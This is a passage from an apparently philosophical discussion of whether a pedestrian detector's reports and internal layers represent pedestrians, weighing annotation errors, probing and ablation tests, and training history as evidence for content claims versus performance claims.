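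| Annotators boxed empty crossings as well as people | Counts only against performance | Counts against the claim about content |
| In paired tests, reports follow the stripes and not the people | Counts only against performance | Counts against the claim about content |
| The detector misses more children than adults | Counts only against performance | Counts only against performance |

On a consumer theory, the most relevant finding would be about the controller. If the braking system had been useful only because it stopped cars before they hit fallen branches, the claim about pedestrians would be hard to defend, however accurately the detector found people.

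Claims about internal states are easier to refute by experiment, because no specification gives those states a meaning. If a well-designed probe finds no information about pedestrians in a layer, or removing that information doesn't change any output, there is little reason to say the layer represents pedestrians for the detector's task. A negative result is weaker if the probe was too simple to find the information or another part of the network compensated for its removal. A layer that passes both tests but is wrong about one pedestrian in ten still represents pedestrians, but not very reliably.

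A very high error rate can sometimes be evidence against a claim about what a detector's reports mean. If the reports had no connection with pedestrians even during training, success at finding pedestrians cannot explain why training kept the detector's weights, so training did not give it the function of finding them. Its designers' purpose could still give it that function, and every report of a pedestrian on an empty road would then be false. A high error rate that began after training, for example when snow covered the lens, is not such evidence, because the earlier successes still explain why training kept the weights.
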